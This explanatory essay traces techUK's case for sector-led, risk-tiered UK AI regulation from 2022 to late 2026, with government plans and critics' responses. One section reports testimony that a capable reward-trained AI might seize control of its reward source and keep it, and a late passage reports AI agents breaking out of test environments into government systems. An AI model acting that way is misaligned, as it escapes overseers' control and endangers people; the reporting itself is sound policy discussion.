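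As well as productivity gains, PwC's *Macroeconomic impact of AI* (2018) included the extra demand that might result if AI made products better or more closely tailored to each customer. As far as PwC knew, nobody had explored this effect "in any great detail". The UK Government's later study, *The wider economic impacts of emerging technologies in the UK*, set out to measure productivity gains and treated better products as a separate channel. Other forecasters got very different results. McKinsey's *Artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom* put the potential boost by 2030 at 22%, more than twice PwC's 10%. Because the estimates differ so much, the 10% is better understood as one consultancy's scenario than as something to expect.

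PwC advises companies on AI and was probably a techUK member when techUK cited its research for the government. One of its staff, Maria Axente, became chair of techUK's AI committee in April 2022, but the figure came earlier and there is no sign that her role affected it.

In the same study, according to Computer Weekly's *AI estimated to provide 10% boost to UK GDP by 2030*, PwC expected AI to have a broadly neutral long-term effect on the total number of jobs but to cause large shifts between sectors. It expected finance and retail, two of the sectors Holden mentioned, to be among those losing jobs overall. The benefits were more likely to go to London and the South East than to industrial areas in the Midlands and the North, and PwC thought that greater adoption would widen existing regional income inequalities. techUK had said in 2021 that guidance and cooperation with industry would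 help to spread the benefits to every part of the UK. According to PwC's analysis, this would also require retraining and investment in the places that stood to lose.

The 10% forecast, even if correct, would support techUK's argument less than it seems to, because it would include everything AI might add to the economy, even gains from what companies would do without government help. To justify public spending on adoption, or a particular kind of regulation, techUK needed to show how much of the gain depended on those policies. Holden gave the committee no such estimate.

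## What kind of AI regulation did techUK want, and how well did its case hold up?

techUK set out the regulation it wanted in *Governance for an AI future* (2022), a short paper that came out on 15 March, the month in which the government was supposed to publish its white paper. techUK began with a problem of trust. In an international poll, only 35% of people in Great Britain said they trusted companies that use AI as much as companies that don't. techUK thought clear rules could raise that figure and so encourage adoption, provided they made it "easier, not harder" for companies to understand their responsibilities.

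Its first recommendation was to rank AI by risk and concentrate requirements on the riskiest uses. techUK described AI as "a general class of software" that includes many techniques, so rules for all of it would burden harmless uses. If companies had to file extensive reports on a supply-chain tool, for example, some might not use it. The ranking would take account of the likelihood and severity of harm, including psychological harm, damage to the environment and infringements of fundamental rights.

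techUK also wanted the government to divide responsibility among everyone in the AI lifecycle, from the people who plan and buy a system to those who build, sell, run and monitor it. Developers can't guarantee that customers will use a product as intended, and they can't follow every later change to it. Buyers, for their part, would adopt AI more readily if they knew what others had already checked.

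The third recommendation was to foster a market in AI assurance. Checks by different firms would mean little unless they met the same baseline requirements, which techUK wanted industry to help set. It pointed to cyber security, where providers of essential services already had to complete risk assessments. Only high-risk AI systems would need such an assessment.

Finally, techUK wanted new measures to avoid repeating or contradicting existing law. Equality and data protection law already applied to AI, and regulators such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) knew their own fields. techUK worried most about small companies, which might give up on AI if the paperwork became too confusing.

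Six months earlier, techUK had called technology-specific regulation undesirable. Tiers of requirements for AI are technology-specific regulation, even if most uses would fall into a tier with no requirements.

### Two uses at opposite ends of the scale

Katherine Holden gave the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee a good example of a low-risk tool on 25 January 2023. During the pandemic, an algorithm at the online grocer Ocado found that taking bottled water off sale would free enough space in delivery vans to serve 6,000 more customers a week. If the algorithm had been wrong, Ocado would have lost some money and could have put the water back on sale the next day. Under techUK's scheme, such a tool would face no extra duties, though ordinary law would still apply.

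By contrast, a system that looks for breast cancer in scans surely belongs in the top tier, because a hospital that relied on a flawed one could miss cancers. Manish Patel, who runs the healthcare AI company Jiva.ai, told the same hearing about one that got excellent results until an analysis found that it was reading the diagnosis from a corner of the image.

techUK did not work through a case like this, but its principles suggest how the duties would fall. The developer would have to find out which parts of the image the system relied on. The hospital would check that it suited its own patients and scanners, and would keep watching for missed cancers. An independent assurance firm might test it on images without the giveaway markings.

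Much of this would happen anyway, because the MHRA already expects clinical trials of such systems, and techUK did not want new rules to repeat existing ones. The scheme would make more difference in recruitment, where the Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees equality law but cannot fine companies that break it. techUK did not say who would enforce the new duties there.

The risk tiers would also be harder to define than techUK implied. It listed business pricing among the low-risk uses, but an insurer's pricing software can set premiums that some people can't afford.

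### Who is responsible for general-purpose AI?

techUK made a special case for developers of general-purpose AI, who "cannot predict what these will be used for" or how others will build on them. It argued that a framework that emphasised only developers would give them "an undue level of responsibility".

This is right for some risks. If a company builds a medical advice service on someone else's language model, only that company knows that patients will ask about chest pain, and it should test the answers. But a developer can find some faults without knowing how its model will be used. The government's list of concerns about language models, published that July, included leaks of private information from the training data, harmful output and learned stereotypes. The developer chose the training data, and its customers usually cannot inspect that data. techUK proposed that responsibility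 should go to whoever can reasonably deal with a risk. That principle would give developers of general-purpose AI substantial duties of their own, though techUK did not draw that conclusion.

techUK's approach could also leave nobody responsible for some risks. A customer might adapt a model just before the developer updates it, so that neither has tested the version people use. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software is the deployer, and is unlikely to assess the risks. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, also worried about large amounts of false or low-quality information and about the concentration of economic power in a few AI companies. Neither problem comes from a single use that a regulator could assign to a risk tier. A sufficiently capable system might also do harm inside the company that made it, before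 it has any customers.

English law may fill part of this gap. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal panel, published a statement on liability for AI in July 2026. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, the panel thought developers and deployers would probably be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. It thought they would probably not be liable for misuse by bad actors, unless the AI was obviously dangerous. So techUK's point about foresight has some legal force. But English courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, so a developer could not escape liability just because it had not foreseen what a customer's product would do.

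Contracts will probably settle most questions of liability between companies, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *AI liability*. But an injured member of the public usually has no contract with the developer and would have to sue for negligence.

### The government's plan and techUK's response

DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) followed on 18 July. Nadine Dorries, the secretary of state, wanted a "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking" framework. DCMS proposed six principles covering safety, security, transparency, fairness, legal responsibility and people's ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators would decide what these meant in their own fields, and the principles would have no legal force at first.

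| Subject | techUK, March 2022 | DCMS, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Tiers with clearly defined categories and criteria | Each regulator sets its own thresholds; no fixed central list |
| Responsibility | Duties divided by stage of the AI lifecycle | An identifiable person or company is always liable; the division is left open |
| Assurance | A market with consistent baseline requirements | A possible tool for putting the principles into practice |
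| Existing law | No repetition or contradiction | Existing regulators apply the principles and coordinate with each other |

techUK welcomed the plan the same day in techUK's *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (2022). Sue Daley was pleased that ministers had recognised the importance of context and the need to avoid duplication, and she pointed out that techUK had raised both issues in March. She also urged them to finish the white paper, since companies were already adapting to other countries' proposals.

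She did not mention the biggest difference between the two plans. techUK had wanted clear tiers of risk, but DCMS thought a central list would soon become outdated and would treat similar systems alike even where their risks differed. Under the DCMS plan, one regulator could treat a product as high-risk while another left it alone.

DCMS acknowledged that, under the existing system, small businesses struggled to tell which laws applied to them, regulators had unequal powers and expertise, and some current risks might be "already inadequately addressed". It saw no need for legislation yet but did not rule it out.

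techUK submitted a formal response to the plan in late September 2022 and later summarised its main points for the financial regulators and for MPs. It asked the government to review the existing rules, guidance and standards on AI, at home and abroad, and publish a map of the overlaps and gaps. It also wanted an expanded version of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the regulators of competition, communications, data protection and finance coordinate their work. Smaller groups of regulators would deal with difficult technologies such as live facial recognition, which picks out faces in a crowd as people pass a camera.

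In its reply to the financial regulators, techUK suggested that such groups could agree on risk categories for particular technologies. This looks like a more modest version of the tiers it had proposed in March. Faculty, an AI company and techUK member, reported in *Our response to the UK Government's plans on AI Regulation* (2022) that techUK thought risk could be ambiguous and that leaving companies to determine it was risky. That is a surprisingly cautious view for a trade association, and a reason to be wary of calling its position simply "light regulation".

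Elsewhere in its reply to the financial regulators, techUK was less cautious. It opposed new responsibilities for senior managers whose firms use AI, arguing that existing conduct rules applied whether a person or a machine made a decision. It also opposed any metric for the benefits and risks of AI because it thought such a metric could mislead people and stifle innovation. Risk tiers don't strictly need a metric, but somebody has to estimate how likely and severe each harm is, and techUK did not explain how.

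### The critics of sector-led regulation

The digital rights group Open Rights Group (2022) sent ministers a much more hostile response that September. It warned that sector-by-sector privacy law in the United States had produced an incoherent patchwork that quickly became obsolete. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Britain has data protection and equality laws that cover nearly every sector.

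The group's point about legal powers is stronger. A regulator needs a basis in law to force a company to do anything, and DCMS was offering principles without that basis. The competition regulator, the CMA, also stressed that regulators needed suitable tools to intervene against the most harmful practices. In its summaries of its response, techUK mentions capacity and coordination but not new powers. Even with more staff and a clearer view of the gaps in regulation, a regulator could not act where it had no authority.

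Open Rights Group also rejected the idea that loose rules help innovation. It argued that businesses benefit from clear boundaries, that weak enforcement rewards those who ignore the law, and that British companies might develop products they could not legally sell abroad. techUK agreed that companies need clarity and public trust, so the two disagreed mainly about how much of the framework should be binding. Neither offered much evidence about how regulation had affected innovation.

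Roberts and colleagues, assessing the March 2023 white paper, were more sympathetic to the sector-led approach. Like techUK, they thought AI in medicine needed closer scrutiny than AI in supply chains, and they praised Britain's work on assurance. But they doubted that regulators could cope. A study for the government had found "significant readiness gaps", and the equalities regulator had produced no AI guidance between 2018 and 2021. They also warned that audits could become "ethics washing" without effective standards.

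Roberts and colleagues' most serious objection concerned general-purpose AI. If regulators interpreted the same principles differently, companies might look for the most lenient one, and even a well-resourced central team would find it hard to coordinate the regulators. They thought a sector-based approach was unlikely to be enough, especially from a government that was weakening regulation in general. techUK had proposed more coordination, which would help with inconsistent rules but do little about harms outside every regulator's remit.

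At the January 2023 hearing, Holden criticised the European Union's proposed AI Act as inflexible, particularly its "static list" of high-risk uses. She also said the UK's rules must be compatible with other countries' rules, and that the Act would apply to British companies whose AI systems produced outputs in the EU. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, saw "a bit of a contradiction" in this. Holden replied that she was not completely against the EU's approach, which was "just a different approach", and that it would take time to see which was better.

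There is no logical contradiction, because a single product can satisfy two countries' different laws. In practice, though, a British company that sells in Europe has to meet the EU's requirements anyway, so lighter rules at home save it less than they seem to. Holden's phrase "static list" was also a little unfair, because the European Commission's proposal would have let the Commission add uses within the areas already listed. She had better grounds for her general worry about inflexibility, since European lawmakers were soon revising their draft to deal with large language models.

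Butler was also uneasy about facial recognition and mentioned Randall Reid, an American who spent almost a week in jail over a robbery he had nothing to do with. Holden agreed that the government should concentrate on cases like police use of the technology, although she thought a full ban might stifle innovation. She favoured using existing regulators because it would be faster. Once the white paper was out, she said, "we can start tomorrow", without waiting for Parliament. This was an advantage only where regulators already had the powers they needed.

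### The question about a dystopian future

Earlier in the same hearing, Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, had warned that AI better than humans at most tasks "could kill everyone". He likened training an AI system with rewards to training a bear with treats. The bear might obey for a while, but it would probably take the treats by force if it could. He argued that a sufficiently capable AI system might take control of whatever provides its reward, then put all the energy it could get into keeping that control and leave none for people.

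Cohen thought regulation could prevent this by restricting algorithms that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world. That would regulate the technology itself, which techUK opposed. Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, agreed with Cohen and called the bleak scenario realistic.

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP who doubted the scenario, later asked what governments should consider when regulating AI to make sure it didn't happen. Holden, who answered first, supported the government's plan and asked for regulators with more capacity and better coordination, using live facial recognition as her example. She said this was "how we stop that dystopian future."

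Her answer did not deal with Cohen's warning. Facial recognition can be used to oppress people, but no one fears that it will seize power on its own, and no existing regulator was responsible for AI systems that might. Metcalfe's question was broad and she had little time to think, so her answer doesn't prove that techUK had considered the risk and dismissed it. Still, Patel answered the same question by separating simple predictive tools from AI "working towards a more human-like intelligence", which he thought needed more rigorous regulation. The MPs took the subject seriously enough to list an "existential challenge" among the twelve challenges in the Science and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023).

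### Did techUK influence the policy?

techUK certainly had access. Holden told the MPs that it had met DCMS and other teams "many times" about the white paper and that they were broadly heading in the right direction. The July 2022 plan also shared much of techUK's thinking.

But ministers had held the same basic view for years. In 2018 they agreed with the House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". techUK was only one of the witnesses who had argued for this. Its best chance to influence ministers came after September 2021, when they reopened the question in the National AI Strategy. They then kept the sector-led approach, but they also wanted lighter regulation generally after Brexit, and the CBI reported that businesses across the economy welcomed their plan.

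techUK also wanted some things that ministers had not already planned. Ministers did not adopt its central tiers of risk. They also did not divide up responsibility, admitting in the white paper that it was "not yet clear" how to do so. They did promise a central team to monitor risks, identify gaps and help regulators coordinate, which resembles what techUK had asked for in September. But DCMS had already raised the possibility of new central machinery in July. techUK may well have affected some details, but on the main question it seems to have supported a policy that ministers already favoured.

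### techUK's position and UK law in late 2026

techUK still wants much the same things. Its current priorities, according to techUK's *AI & Data*, include a fair division of liability across the companies that build and use AI, and expert oversight, on which it works with the government's AI Security Institute. In February 2026 techUK asked the MHRA for separate routes for lower-risk and higher-risk medical AI, and complained that unclear responsibilities led to duplicated checks. In May, techUK reported that questions about liability were "going unanswered in vendor conversations every day". It had asked the government to settle those responsibilities four years earlier.

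Assurance has made more progress. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) reports that the UK market was worth over £1 billion in 2024 and employs more than 12,000 people. techUK now leads the industry group of a government-backed consortium that is writing a voluntary code of ethics for assurance practitioners. But the field still lacks the consistent baseline that techUK wanted in 2022. techUK acknowledges that there is no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

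Britain has no general AI law, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that it doesn't need a special liability regime for AI either (Society for Computers and Law, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). Ministers have been less sure about the most advanced systems. In September a government spokesperson said "we should not assume" that existing rules would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A month later, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government divided over how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

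That October the government also proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would be the kind of technology-specific power that techUK argued against in 2021.

MPs want to go further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including in independent verification of companies' safety claims, controls on how developers use AI internally, powers to stop dangerous systems, and liability and redress. The committee noted that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

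On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. The companies that make them are mostly in the United States and China, and Reynolds argued that if Britain acted alone it could lose access to their technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).
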